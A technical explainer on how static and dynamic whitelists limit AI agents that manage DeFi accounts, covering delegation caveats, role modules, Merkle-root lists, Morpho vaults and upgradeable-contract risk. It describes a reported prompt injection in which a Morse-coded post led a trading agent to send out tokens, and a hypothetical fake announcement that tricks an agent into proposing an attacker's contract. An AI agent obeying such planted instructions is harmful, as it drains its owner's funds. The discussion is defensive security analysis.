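# Static and dynamic whitelists for delegated DeFi agents, and the risk from upgradeable contracts

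## How an agent gets limited access to a DeFi account

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is the lending, trading and investing of digital tokens through programs on a public blockchain, with no bank or broker in between. Some token owners let a software agent, often driven by a large language model, manage their tokens. They usually limit the agent with a whitelist, a list of the programs it may use. A static whitelist is fixed when the owner grants the agent permission, while a dynamic whitelist can change while that permission is in force. Both identify programs by address, and at many addresses someone other than the token owner can replace the program. The protection a whitelist gives therefore depends partly on people the owner has never dealt with.

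### Contracts, addresses and tokens

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in sync, so that no single operator can rewrite it. On Ethereum and similar networks, the record also holds programs called smart contracts, or just contracts. Each contract has an address, written as "0x" followed by forty characters. A person or another contract can call a contract's functions. The call specifies the address, the function and the arguments, such as an amount and a recipient. Every computer that checks the transaction runs the code at that address and gets the same result. The sender pays a fee for this computation, which is measured in units of gas.

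A token is also a contract. For example, USDC, which its issuer redeems one for one for US dollars, is a contract that keeps a table of balances, and a payment lowers one balance and raises another. When a different contract has to collect tokens itself, the holder calls the token's "approve" function to give that contract an allowance, which is a standing right to move tokens up to a set amount. The contract can then take up to that amount without further consent, even months later. Many applications ask for a practically unlimited allowance, which saves the user from having to approve again.

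An agent that manages savings typically uses lending pools, vaults and routers. A lending pool takes tokens from suppliers and lends them to borrowers, who post collateral and pay interest. A vault issues shares in return for deposits, which it invests according to some strategy, often in other contracts. Depositors redeem their shares to withdraw their money. A router swaps one token for another by passing the trade through one or more markets.

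### An account that can take limited orders

The simplest Ethereum account is controlled by one private key, a secret number the holder uses to sign every transaction. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, that such an account cannot apply rules of its own, so it does not allow delegation at the protocol level. An owner could give the agent the key, but the agent would then have full control of the account. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, likens the key to a bearer asset because whoever holds it has control, and the owner cannot revoke that control from someone who has a copy.

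A smart account solves this by being a contract itself. Its code determines which requests to carry out, so the owner can keep the main key and give the agent a separate key with narrower rights. Two standards have made such accounts practical. ERC-4337, from 2021, required no change to the network's own rules because it carries requests to smart accounts through a separate queue and a shared entry contract. EIP-7702, which came with Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, lets an ordinary one-key account use contract code. Xia and colleagues cite measurements showing that creating a basic ERC-4337 account uses 381,489 gas, about 18 times as much as a plain transfer. They also cite a security analysis by Qi and colleagues, who found attack routes that exist only where the two standards interact.

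The permission is a delegation. ERC-7710, a proposed Ethereum application standard, describes three parties to it. The delegator is the account that grants the permission, the delegate is whoever may use it, and the delegation manager is a contract that validates each use and then has the delegator's account carry out the action. An account can be its own manager. The proposal lists bounded permissions for AI agents among its intended uses. Some owners instead use a signing service, a company whose servers check each request against the owner's rules before signing it.

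### An invented example

The following account is invented, and it will serve as the example throughout. It is a smart account that holds 100,000 USDC. Its owner has given an agent a delegation that runs for 30 days and covers three target contracts:

| Target contract | Functions the agent may call | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One lending pool | supply, withdraw | earn interest from borrowers |
| One vault | deposit, redeem | earn a return from the vault's strategy |
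| One router | swap | exchange one token for another |

The agent may move at most 5,000 USDC a day out of the account. The pool, the vault and the router each need a token allowance before they can collect USDC, and the size of those allowances is decided separately from the terms of the delegation.

### The path of one call

Suppose the agent has already moved 2,500 USDC today and now wants to supply another 2,000 to the lending pool, which already has its allowance. *Delegation*, a documentation page from MetaMask, the company behind a widely used Ethereum wallet, describes the steps in its own system. The owner has already created the delegation, attached the conditions, signed it and sent it to the agent. The signed delegation can be stored in an ordinary database until the agent uses it, which is when the remaining steps happen.

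1. The agent writes the call (the pool's address, the function "supply", the amount 2,000 USDC) and submits it to the delegation manager along with the signed delegation.
2. The manager verifies the owner's signature.
3. The manager runs each condition that the owner attached. Is the pool on the list? Is "supply" one of the permitted functions? Do 2,500 and 2,000 together stay within 5,000? Has the delegation expired?
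4. If every condition holds, the manager has the owner's account make the call. To the pool, the caller is the owner's account, and the agent does not appear.
5. The pool uses its allowance to collect 2,000 USDC and credits the account with a deposit.
6. The manager runs any conditions that apply after the call, such as a minimum balance that must remain.

A request for another 1,000 USDC on the same day would fail at the third step, because the total would reach 5,500. According to MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers*, each condition is a separate small contract called a caveat enforcer. If any enforcer rejects the call, the whole transaction reverts, which undoes all its changes even if the pool has already collected the money. Whoever submitted the transaction still pays for the gas.

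A delegation without any enforcer lets the agent do whatever the account itself can do, so the agent is limited only where the owner has attached an enforcer. MetaMask warns that enforcers protect the execution but do not guarantee the state afterwards. In the formal model of Xia and colleagues, a permission policy is a function P(a, t, s) that returns "allow" or "deny" for an agent a, a transaction t and the current state s of the blockchain. The function includes the state because the answer depends on things like the date and the amount already spent. The state also includes the code at every address, so a policy could in principle take that code into account, but the conditions in the third step above only compare the pool's address with the list.

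An agent also cannot assume that its permission is still valid. ERC-7710 tells applications to simulate each call before submitting it, because the delegation may have expired or the owner may have revoked it. Even a successful simulation can be out of date by the time the call runs.

### Why owners restrict agents to a list

Algithami, whose survey covers 317 works on agents and blockchains, describes a mismatch between language models, which can give different outputs for the same input and sometimes invent facts, and blockchain transactions, which cannot be undone once final. Pending transactions are also publicly visible, so other traders can profit by placing their own orders before and after a large swap. An agent can therefore lose money even on a trade that its owner would have approved.

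An attacker can also get an agent to make a harmful call by planting instructions in text the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), a user of the social network X hid a payment order in Morse code on 4 May 2026, and the chatbot Grok decoded it in a public reply. Bankrbot, a trading agent that acted on such replies, then sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000, out of a wallet linked to Grok. A Bankr developer said that 80% of the funds came back. The transfer is on the public record, but the original post is gone, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) gives the Morse-code detail only as reported.

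This did not require a stolen key. The developer also said that an earlier version of the agent ignored replies from Grok, but that this block was lost when the team rewrote the software. A rule in the agent's software lasts only as long as the developers remember to keep it, and an attacker who can persuade the agent can also persuade it to ignore a rule in its instructions. CryptoSlate's article recommends setting lists of permitted recipients and spending limits in code outside the model, and a delegation is one way to do this. In the invented example, a hidden order to pay USDC directly to a stranger would fail even if it convinced the agent, because a direct payment is a call to the USDC contract, which is not on the list.

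The list doesn't prevent poor choices among the permitted calls. An agent can still mistakenly swap 5,000 USDC a day for a worthless token if the router offers a market in it.

### Permission and authority

Limiting an agent's access calls for the distinction between permission and authority that Mark Miller drew in his doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006). Permission covers the actions a program may take directly on the things it has access to, while authority covers all the effects it can cause, whether directly or through other programs. In Miller's example, Alice may write to the password file on a Unix computer and Bob may not, but Bob may send Alice messages, and she writes whatever he asks into the file. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file without having permission to do so. Inspecting the permissions alone would not reveal this authority, because it also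 depends on Alice's behaviour. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms.

In a delegation, authority means everything that can happen to the owner's funds because the permission exists, whoever causes it. The agent in the example has permission to call five functions on three contracts, but its authority is much wider. The pool lends the owner's USDC to strangers, who may fail to repay. The vault may invest it in contracts that the owner never put on any list. The terms in the table also don't specify a recipient. In many lending pools, the "withdraw" function takes the recipient's address as an argument, so an agent that can choose the address can send the money to somebody else using only a permitted function on a permitted contract. An owner who notices this gap can close it by adding a condition on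 the recipient.

The daily cap has a similar gap because it limits how much USDC can leave the account each day, not the total that has left. An agent that supplies the full 5,000 USDC every day and withdraws nothing will have 50,000 in the pool after ten days and all 100,000 after twenty, well within the 30-day term. The account then has no USDC left for the cap to protect, and the safety of the money depends on the pool.

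Security engineers have long recommended giving each program the least privilege it needs, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Miller says it is unclear whether they meant the least permission or the least authority, and that the difference is enormous. A short whitelist reduces an agent's permission, but its effect on the agent's authority depends on how the listed contracts behave.

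Miller offers a way to be precise about this. Call the authority that a program will ever actually have EA, for eventual authority. Nobody can calculate EA in general, because it depends on everything that the programs involved will do. One can, however, calculate larger sets that are sure to contain it:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

TA, the widest, is based only on who can reach what, with every program assumed to behave as badly as possible. In the example, it contains anything that the pool, the vault and the router could do with the owner's deposits and allowances if their code were hostile. TA is easy to work out and always safe to rely on, but it would rule out nearly every useful arrangement. BA is narrower because it takes into account the known behaviour of some programs. An owner relies on BA when they put the pool on the list after reading its code and finding that it pays withdrawals only to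 depositors or to recipients the depositors choose.

That reasoning holds as long as the contract still runs the code the owner read. A proxy is a contract that keeps its own address and stored data but runs code from another contract, the implementation. Whoever controls the proxy can point it to a different implementation, and the next call to the same address runs different code.

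## Whitelists fixed when the permission is granted

A static whitelist is part of what the owner signs. The draft Ethereum standard ERC-7710 defines one function, "redeemDelegations", through which an agent uses its permission, and leaves the permission's format, including any whitelist, to each delegation manager. MetaMask's Delegation Framework, a set of contracts that implements the standard, puts the whitelist inside the signed permission.

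### What the owner signs

A delegation in this framework is a short record that contains the addresses of the delegator and the delegate, a list of caveats, and a few fields that distinguish it from other delegations. Each caveat consists of the address of an enforcer contract and that enforcer's terms, a string of bytes that the enforcer decodes into its settings. For a whitelist, the terms encode the permitted addresses.

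The owner signs a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the record's contents. Adding or removing an address in the terms changes the hash, so the old signature no longer matches and the manager rejects the altered record unless the owner signs it again.

However, signing a new delegation does not cancel the old one. If the owner signs a second delegation that leaves out the vault, the agent can still use the first until it expires or the owner disables it. Consensys Diligence's *MetaMask DeleGator* (2024), a security audit of the framework, explains that the owner disables a delegation by calling "disableDelegation". The manager then records the delegation's hash on the blockchain and rejects any further use.

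In simplified form, the check runs like this:

```
redeem(delegation, signature, call):
    require caller == delegation.delegate
    require signature matches hash(delegation)
    require hash(delegation) not in disabled
    for each caveat in delegation.caveats:
        caveat.enforcer.beforeHook(caveat.terms, call)
    delegation.delegator.execute(call)
    for each caveat in delegation.caveats:
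        caveat.enforcer.afterHook(caveat.terms, call)

AllowedTargets.beforeHook(terms, call):
    require call.target in terms

AllowedMethods.beforeHook(terms, call):
    require first 4 bytes of call.data in terms
```

The first four bytes of a call's data are the selector, which identifies the function by its name and the types of its arguments. The selector for the token function "transfer(address,uint256)" is 0xa9059cbb.

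### The example's list as caveats

MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists the ready-made conditions. With them, the invented account's delegation looks like this:

| Caveat | Terms |
|---|---|
| allowedTargets | the addresses of the pool, the vault and the router |
| allowedMethods | supply, withdraw, deposit, redeem, swap |
| timestamp | valid until 30 days after signing |
| a custom enforcer | at most 5,000 USDC a day out of the account |

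The last row needs a custom enforcer because none of the ready-made ones fits. MetaMask's "erc20PeriodTransfer" caps token transfers per period, but *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that it only allows calls to the token's own "transfer" function. The agent in the example instead calls the pool, which collects the USDC, so this caveat would block everything the agent is supposed to do. Another ready-made caveat, "erc20BalanceChange", compares the account's balance before and after any call, but it limits each use of the delegation and keeps no daily total.

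The framework accepts custom enforcers, so the owner can commission one that adds up each day's outflow. This new code would need its own review. If the enforcer compares balances, money arriving during a call could hide an outflow. Consensys Diligence's second audit, *MetaMask Delegation Framework* (2024), advises extra caution about relying on balance changes alone, because the contract being called can trigger other transfers before the check finishes.

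### Separate lists allow every combination

The table has one list of targets and another of functions. MetaMask's *Use the function call scope* builds a delegation from the same two kinds of list, and a call passes if its target is on the first and its function is on the second. Three targets and five functions therefore allow 15 pairs, although the owner intended only five. Most of the extra pairs are harmless here. For example, the router has no "supply" function, so calling "supply" on it would normally fail.

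A problem arises when two listed contracts share a function. Suppose the owner wants the agent to manage its own token allowances, and adds the USDC contract to the targets and "approve" to the functions. There are now 24 pairs of target and function, of which the owner wanted six. In many vaults the shares are tokens, with an "approve" function that has the same selector, so the agent can also call "approve" on such a vault and let a stranger take the owner's shares.

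Whitelisting only the intended contract and function still permits too much. MetaMask's example of a function-call delegation permits `approve` on USDC, and without a further condition the agent can choose both the spender and the amount, so it could let any address spend the whole balance. MetaMask also describes an optional limit on the arguments, `allowedCalldata`, which requires certain bytes of the call to equal a given value.

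Putting a single target and a single function in each delegation removes the unwanted pairs, and it also makes the arguments easier to check. Suppose the pool's "withdraw" function takes a token, an amount and a recipient, in that order. Each argument occupies 32 bytes after the four-byte selector, so the recipient starts at byte 68. The delegation for withdrawals would then have these caveats:

```
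allowedTargets:   [pool]
allowedMethods:   [withdraw]
allowedCalldata:  start at byte 68,
                  value = owner's account, padded to 32 bytes
timestamp:        until day 30
```

A withdrawal to any other address fails. The pool's "supply" function may have different arguments at byte 68, so it gets its own delegation, bringing the example's total to five. The daily cap must then apply to their combined spending. If each delegation kept its own count, the agent could supply 5,000 USDC, deposit 5,000 and swap 5,000 on the same day, for a total of 15,000. A custom enforcer could instead keep everything in one delegation, with terms that list each permitted combination of target, function and arguments.

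Array and string arguments are hard to check this way because they have no fixed place in a call's data, which instead contains a pointer to where they start. Consensys Diligence found that a caller can bypass a simple "allowedCalldata" check on such an argument. Many routers take the tokens to trade as an array, so checking the bytes where the array usually sits does not reliably stop the agent from trading a worthless token. Extra caveats can require the pointers to have set values, but Consensys Diligence and MetaMask both call that tedious and error-prone.

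A whitelist also has to restrict the function and its arguments together. You et al. consider a delegation that fixes the first argument to an approved payee but allows any function. If the agent calls "transfer", the payee receives the money, but if it calls "approve", the payee receives an allowance and can send the money anywhere.

The strictest option, "exactExecution", fixes the target, the amount of native currency and all of the calldata, so the agent can decide only when to make the call. This suits scheduled payments much better than investments whose size the agent has to choose.

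### Benefits and costs of a fixed list

The main benefit of a fixed whitelist is that the owner can examine every permitted contract before signing. With three contracts, the owner can manageably read the code or its audits, find out who can upgrade each one, and decide. But what the owner examines has to match what the enforcers will do. Consensys Diligence regards wrong use of enforcers as one of the main security risks, since owners express their intentions in plain language and the terms are raw bytes. Most owners will rely on their wallet to translate between the two.

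A static list also has no editor for an attacker to compromise. To add a contract, the attacker needs the owner's signature, which would usually let them take the funds directly. The limits still apply if the agent passes its permission on, because each further delegation inherits all the earlier caveats and can only add to them, according to MetaMask. The agent could give a trading program access to the router alone, but not to a fourth contract.

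The same rigidity has drawbacks. Suppose the pool's developers release a new version at a new address on day 12, and borrowers move there. The agent can withdraw the owner's USDC from the old pool, but it cannot supply it to the new one. The money earns nothing until the owner has reviewed the new contract and signed again. If an organisation's account needs several signatures, the organisation must collect them again each time the list changes.

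A bad entry is more dangerous than a missing one. If researchers find a flaw in the vault on day 3, the agent can keep depositing for another 27 days unless the owner steps in. The owner cannot remove the vault from a signed list, so they have to disable the whole delegation and sign a new one for the pool and the router. This is another reason to give each target its own delegation. To stop everything at once, the owner can use MetaMask's "nonce" caveat, which ties delegations to a number. Raising that number in one transaction disables every delegation tied to the old one.

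Revocation leaves the token allowances in place, because the USDC contract stores them separately. The vault could still collect whatever remains of its allowance. MetaMask's "approvalRevocation" caveat lets an owner authorise someone to cancel allowances but do nothing else.

How a delegation is stored can affect whether it remains valid after a signer is removed. The version that Consensys Diligence audited in June 2024 also let an owner record a delegation on the blockchain, so that it needed no signature when used. The auditors give the example of Alice, Bob and Carol, who share an account that requires two signatures. If Alice and Bob approve a delegation and Bob and Carol later remove Alice, a signed delegation stops working, but one recorded on the blockchain remains valid until somebody disables it. An organisation that removes a compromised signer would have to look for such delegations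 separately.

If an account uses three well-established contracts, signing again every month is a small burden in exchange for knowing exactly what is on the list. The burden is much larger when an agent is supposed to compare dozens of vaults and move funds as rates change. With a shorter term, a bad entry expires sooner in both cases, even if nobody notices it, but the owner has to sign more often.

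### Whether the checker can change

A fixed whitelist is of little use if somebody can replace the contracts that enforce it. The code of the owner's account is often replaceable. Consensys Diligence audited two ready-made account types, and both are proxies whose implementation the account's controller can change. In ordinary accounts that use EIP-7702, the key holder can sign an authorisation for different code. You et al. treat an authorisation of unknown code as unlimited power over every token in the account. An owner who is tricked into signing one loses the protection of every restriction they placed on their delegations.

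An upgrade of the owner's account can also mislead the agent. If the new code ignores the manager's request, the transaction still succeeds and the enforcers count a use, but the requested action is not carried out. Consensys Diligence suggested that the manager check the account's code against a set of approved implementations before each call. MetaMask replied that users can instead check the result after the call.

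An agent's whitelist should not include the owner's account or the delegation manager, because either can give the agent powers to change the account that only its controller should have. In the audited version, a delegation can make the account call itself, which gives the agent access to the functions that disable and re-enable delegations. An agent with a sufficiently broad delegation could use them to restore another delegation that the owner had disabled. If the agent could make the account call the delegation manager, it could even record a new delegation to itself with no caveats. The example's list prevents both because it contains only the pool, the vault and the router.

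The manager has its own administrator, which can pause and resume all use of delegations and can transfer or give up its role, according to the June 2024 audit. The audit mentions no power to replace the manager's code. A pause does not let anyone take funds, but it can stop the agent from withdrawing from a failing vault, and the owner then has to act with their main key. If the administrator gives up its role during a pause, nobody can ever use delegations through that manager again.

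The enforcers need the same scrutiny. A signed caveat contains an enforcer's address, and the owner may choose any contract as the enforcer. If the custom daily-cap enforcer were a proxy, its upgrade admin could replace the check with code that accepts every amount, without changing the signed delegation. The framework's developers also release new versions. By October 2024, a few months after the first audit, they had added four enforcers and changed the order of some checks. An audit therefore helps only if it covers the contracts whose addresses appear in the delegation.

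### Permits that pass an address check

Even a correct address can come with too much authority. You and colleagues studied this in payments by software agents. In their setting, a buyer approves a mandate M, which specifies the blockchain, the token, the permitted payees, a total cap and a time window. The wallet then signs an object σ, such as a token allowance or a delegation. Auth(σ) is the set of all transfer sequences out of the buyer's account that somebody holding σ could cause. The object respects the mandate if

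Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧

where ⟦M⟧ is the set of transfer sequences that the mandate allows. This is close to Miller's idea of authority, narrowed to movements of tokens.

The team generated 2,130 signed objects, some correct and some with deliberate faults. It ran 62,979 programs against them on a local test network with MetaMask's delegation manager, seven of its enforcers and other payment contracts. Each program tried a short series of steps, such as submitting the object late, using it twice or sending the money to a different recipient. For 1,680 of the objects, at least one program made a transfer that the mandate did not allow.

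The researchers then ran the same objects through the kinds of checks wallets use today. One check compares the displayed payee, amount, token, blockchain and expiry with the mandate. Another accepts only addresses on a list and rejects unlimited allowances. Of the 1,680 objects with a violation, 265 passed both checks.

One of them was a permit, a signed message that creates a token allowance without a separate transaction by the owner. It named the approved payee as the spender and allowed the capped amount, 285.09 USDC. Its deadline was 30.8 hours after signing, before the mandate expired at 46.4 hours. But a permit's deadline only limits when somebody can submit it. The allowance it creates does not expire, and the spender can send the tokens to any recipient. The test program submitted the permit immediately and moved the full 285.09 USDC to an attacker's address 31.9 days after signing.

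The address on the list was correct, so changing the list's length would have made no difference. Of the 265 objects, 90 gave the payee this kind of freedom. The others started too early, slightly exceeded a limit or authorised the same payment twice. For delegated payments, You and colleagues recommend a cap on the amount, a fixed recipient with "transfer" as the only permitted function, and a time limit.

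The 265 objects can't be used to estimate how common such faults are, because the team generated all of them and chose the faults. The study is also about payments, which are complete once the right payee has the money. With a lending pool, the owner also cares what the pool does next. The team's checker, Closure, would reject the example's delegation if it checked it as a payment, because it treats the token as unrestricted whenever a delegation has more than one target.

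### When an outdated list is unsafe

Closure accepted none of the 1,680 objects with a violation and rejected none of the other 450. It uses a registry of contracts with trusted code, which includes a rule for what each contract can do with a signed object. You et al. write that "a stale registry costs usability and never safety", since Closure rejects anything that depends on a contract outside the registry.

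If nobody has registered a new payment contract, Closure refuses payments through it, which inconveniences the user. The registry can also become outdated when a contract already in it changes. Closure would then apply the old rule to the new code and could approve an unsafe payment.

One test in the study shows how this could happen. The team built a payment contract that accepts the same signed message as a genuine one but ignores the recipient in it. Closure rejected all 30 payments signed to this contract because the contract was not in the registry. A weakened version of Closure that trusted any contract in that role accepted all 30. If somebody replaced the code of a registered contract with code that ignored the recipient, the full version of Closure would also accept such payments.

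The study's proof excludes this case because it assumes that registered contracts behave as their source code specifies. You et al. describe the registry as a few audited contracts per blockchain that rarely change. The claim holds for contracts that nobody can change, but an owner cannot assume that every pool and vault on a DeFi whitelist is one of them. If the pool's upgrade admin installs new code on day 20, AllowedTargets still compares the same address with the same signed list and allows the agent's call, as it did on day 1.

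## Whitelists that can change after the permission is granted

With a dynamic whitelist, the agent's permission refers to a list kept somewhere else, such as in a contract's storage or a company's database. Each time the agent makes a call, the contract or server that checks it reads the current list. If someone adds a new vault, the agent can use it without the owner signing a new delegation, but the owner has to trust the list editor, meaning whoever can add or remove entries. Five designs differ mainly in who the editor is and how long a change takes.

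### A role module on the owner's account

The Zodiac Roles Modifier is a contract that attaches to a smart account, usually a Safe, which can require several signatures. Zodiac Wiki's *Zodiac Roles Modifier* describes how a DAO, an organisation governed by votes of its token holders, can use it to let a hired manager invest its treasury. Software can also hold such a role. Almanak's *Set Deployment Permissions*, a user guide for a platform that automates DeFi strategies, relies on the same module.

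A role is a set of permissions, and the agent's address is a member of the role. One address, which the module calls the "owner", configures everything. According to Gnosis Guild's *Zodiac Introduction*, the owner is typically a governance contract or a multisig, an account that needs signatures from several key holders. This address is the list editor, whether or not it belongs to the owner of the funds.

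The module's source code is public on Arbiscan, an index of contracts on the Arbitrum network. For each role, an address has one of three clearances: no calls, any function, or only the functions the editor has listed. The editor changes the clearance with `revokeTarget`, `allowTarget` or `scopeTarget`. None of these functions has a delay, and the code reads the clearance again on every call.

The editor can also attach conditions to a function's arguments, including arrays, and can make several functions share one spending quota that refills daily. This quota would give the invented account its combined cap of 5,000 USDC a day without a custom enforcer.

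`revokeTarget` blocks every call to an address but leaves the list of permitted functions in storage. If an editor later calls `scopeTarget` on the same address, the old functions are permitted again under their old conditions, which the editor may not expect.

An organisation can add a waiting period with a separate module. Zodiac Wiki's *Delay Modifier* describes this period as a set time between the start of a transaction and its execution. If all whitelist edits pass through the module, removals also have to wait. These modules can also have flaws. In June 2026, Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* explained how to check for a vulnerability in versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of the Roles Modifier and version 1.1.0 of the Delay Modifier.

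### A single hash that stands for the whole list

In Veda's vaults, a "strategist" carries out investments within fixed limits, and an agent could be that strategist. A contract called the BoringVault holds the money, and a manager contract checks each call. The manager stores only the whitelist's Merkle root, a single 32-byte hash computed from all the entries.

Suppose the list has four entries. The editor hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains:

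```
h1 = hash(pool,  supply,   credit owner's account)
h2 = hash(pool,  withdraw, pay owner's account)
h3 = hash(vault, deposit,  shares to owner's account)
h4 = hash(vault, redeem,   pay owner's account)

a    = hash(h1, h2)
b    = hash(h3, h4)
root = hash(a, b)
```

To deposit in the vault, the agent sends the call with a proof consisting of the hashes h4 and a. The manager computes h3 from the call, combines it with h4 to get b, and combines a with b to get a root. If this root equals the stored root, the call goes ahead. If the agent changes the recipient, h3 changes and so does the computed root. Finding other hashes that lead to the stored root is computationally infeasible.

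The proof stays short because each extra hash doubles the number of entries it can cover. Mantle's *Merkle Verification* describes a vault with 60 entries in a tree with room for 64, so a proof needs six hashes. Each entry includes a function and the addresses among its arguments, which avoids the unwanted pairs that separate lists of targets and functions allow. The contract's code on Etherscan shows that the manager also keeps a separate root for each strategist, so two agents can work for the same vault under different lists.

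According to Veda's *Policy Manager & Merkle Trees*, the editor changes the list by computing a new tree off-chain and setting its root on the manager. The new root applies from the next call. Every old proof then fails, even for entries that stayed on the list, so the agent has to get new proofs.

Each edit made through the Roles Modifier leaves a public record that includes the target's address. When a whitelist is stored as a Merkle root, someone who sees only the new root, without the tree, cannot tell whether the editor added a well-known pool or a thief's contract. Veda has a service that lets customers fetch and review a pending tree before its root goes on the blockchain, but it requires an access key.

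Veda's documentation sets no standard waiting period and does not specify who may replace the root, so an owner has to check both for each vault. Superform's *Merkle Trees* describes a similar design in which a manager proposes a new root and can set it only after a delay. But a new root can add and remove entries at the same time, so delaying every new root also delays removals.

### A vault that chooses its own investments

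Morpho is a lending protocol. Its Vaults V2 can invest through contracts called adapters, each of which connects a vault to one source of interest. Each vault keeps a list of adapters and caps how much money may be exposed to a particular risk, such as one type of collateral.

Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities* describes four vault roles. The Owner appoints the Curator and the Sentinels but cannot add adapters. The Curator chooses adapters, sets caps and appoints the Allocator. The Allocator moves money among the adapters, a job Morpho suggests a bot can do. A Sentinel can lower caps, bring money back into the vault and cancel the Curator's pending changes. If an agent is the Allocator, the adapters and caps are its whitelist.

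Adding an adapter goes through a timelock, a contract rule that delays a change before it takes effect. The Curator submits the change, everyone can see it while it waits, and afterwards anyone can execute it. Raising a cap works the same way, but lowering one takes effect immediately. According to Morpho's *Timelock*, each function has its own delay, which starts at zero in a new vault. To shorten a delay, the Curator must first wait out the current one, so a thief with the Curator's key can't set it to zero and add an adapter the same day.

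Vaults listed in Morpho's own app must meet minimum delays. The app's page for *Steakhouse High Yield USDC Edition*, a vault with about 415 million USDC, lists a minimum of three days for adding an adapter or raising a cap and seven days for removing an adapter. Vaults not listed in the app can have shorter delays or none.

This design matters even to an owner with a static whitelist. If the vault in the invented example were a Morpho vault, its address would stay on the signed list while its Curator added adapters, which give the money new places to go. Morpho says the vault's own code cannot be upgraded, but each new adapter still changes the owner's exposure.

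### A registry kept by somebody else

A list can also be stored in a registry, a contract that one organisation maintains and many accounts or vaults use. This saves each owner from reviewing the same contracts, but one wrong entry can affect everyone who relies on the registry.

Morpho has a whitelist for adapters, called a registry. According to Morpho's *Adapter Registry*, Morpho's governance approves the entries, and a vault can tie itself to the registry by permanently giving up the right to switch to another. The vault's Curator can then choose only from approved adapters. Morpho's listing policy requires every vault in the app to tie itself to the registry in this way.

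Morpho's registry allows additions but no removals, so that Morpho's governance cannot break vaults by removing an adapter they already use. An approved adapter stays in the registry even if researchers find a flaw in it, and each vault has to protect itself by lowering its own caps.

### Rules on a wallet company's server

In the fifth design, a wallet company keeps the list off the blockchain and acts as a signing service, holding all or part of the signing key. The list is a setting in the customer's account, and an edit usually takes effect from the next request. Some services can require several people to approve an edit.

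The server can check things that are awkward to check in a contract, such as the time since a human last reviewed the agent. But outsiders cannot see its rules or when they change. An attacker who breaks into the company, or into the customer's administrator account, could rewrite the list without leaving a record on the blockchain. Removing a target from the list also does not cancel transactions that the server has already signed, so the agent can still submit any it has kept back.

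### Who can change each list, and how fast

| Design | Who can add | Who can remove | Delay | Effect on permissions already granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zodiac Roles Modifier | the address that configures the module | the same address | none built in | from the next call |
| Veda's Merkle root | whoever the vault authorises to set the root | the same party | no standard delay | from the next call, with new proofs |
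| Morpho Vaults V2 | the Curator | the Curator removes adapters; the Curator or a Sentinel can cut caps to zero | for vaults in the app, at least 3 days to add and 7 to remove an adapter; cutting caps is immediate | from the next allocation |
| Morpho's registry | Morpho's governance | nobody | set by the governance process | once a vault's Curator adds the new adapter |
| Wallet company's rules | the customer's administrators | the same people | usually none | from the next signing request |

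### Getting the vault's new version onto the list

Suppose the invented account uses the Roles Modifier, and the owner edits the whitelist through a multisig that requires two of three keys. By day 12 the account has deposited 40,000 USDC in the vault and still holds 60,000. The vault's developers then release version 2 at a new address, and the agent plans to move the deposit there.

The agent cannot add the new vault itself. kpk, an asset manager that uses the module, describes a process in which the manager proposes a new set of permissions and the owner of the assets approves and deploys it. With an agent in the manager's place, the proposal might contain four calls:

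```
scopeTarget(role, vault2)
scopeFunction(role, vault2, deposit,
              shares to owner's account, daily quota applies)
scopeFunction(role, vault2, redeem, pay owner's account)
USDC.approve(vault2, 40,000)
```

The first three calls edit the list, and the fourth gives the new vault a token allowance. Once two key holders have signed and the calls have run, the agent can start redeeming the old shares and depositing the money in the new vault. It can move up to 5,000 USDC a day, so the move takes eight days.

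Suppose an attacker publishes a fake announcement containing their own contract's address, and the agent reads it. The proposal looks the same except for one address. The attacker's contract can have working "deposit" and "redeem" functions, so a small test deposit succeeds. If the key holders approve the change because the agent's earlier proposals were fine, the attacker can use the token allowance to take 40,000 USDC at once. The daily quota doesn't help, because it limits only what the agent does. An allowance of 5,000 USDC, renewed as needed, would limit this theft to 5,000 at a time.

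The key holders therefore need to get the address from a source other than the agent. A link in the agent's proposal may lead to the attacker's announcement. They could instead open the developers' site from a bookmark they saved earlier, and compare the contract's code with the audited version.

An attacker with two of the three editor keys can add their own address to the role, whitelist every function of the USDC contract, and send themselves the remaining 60,000 USDC, all without a proposal. The conditions and the quota don't prevent this, because the same editor can change them. In this design the editor's authority covers the whole account, so its keys need the same protection as the owner's main key.

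Under Morpho's design, someone who steals the Curator's key still has to wait before a new adapter can receive money. A Sentinel can cancel the change during the delay. Morpho's *Emergency Procedures (Vaults V2)* also calls for the Owner to replace the Curator immediately. A thief with the Owner's key is harder to stop, because they can appoint a new Curator and dismiss the Sentinels without delay. New adapters still have to wait, but depositors may have to use that time to withdraw their money. These protections work only if somebody is watching the vault and its delays are longer than zero.

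### Why additions should be slower than removals

Delaying an addition to the whitelist usually costs little. Suppose version 2 of the vault pays two percentage points more interest a year. Waiting three days to move 40,000 USDC then costs 40,000 × 0.02 × 3/365, or about 6.60 USDC, while a bad entry could cost the whole 40,000. The wait only helps if somebody checks the new entry during it, and on these figures it is worthwhile if those checks stop a bad entry more than once in about 6,000 additions.

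Sometimes an addition is urgent. If the account has borrowed against collateral and can repay only through a contract that isn't on the list, a three-day wait could end with the lender selling the collateral. An owner can reduce this risk by listing the repayment route in advance, or by allowing urgent additions to be approved with more signatures than usual.

The case for immediate removal is that a flawed contract can lose everything within minutes, while a mistaken removal normally only interrupts the agent's work. That limited harm also makes it safer to let more people, or an automatic monitor, remove contracts. Morpho rates the theft of a Sentinel's key as the least severe compromise, because the thief can cancel legitimate changes and pull money back into the vault but cannot take it.

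Quickly removing a contract from the whitelist can do harm if it also blocks withdrawals. With the Roles Modifier, calling `revokeTarget` for the old vault blocks `redeem` as well as `deposit`. If the vault is failing and other depositors are leaving, the agent can't withdraw the owner's 40,000 USDC. The owner has to restore the permission or withdraw with the main key, and by then there may be little left.

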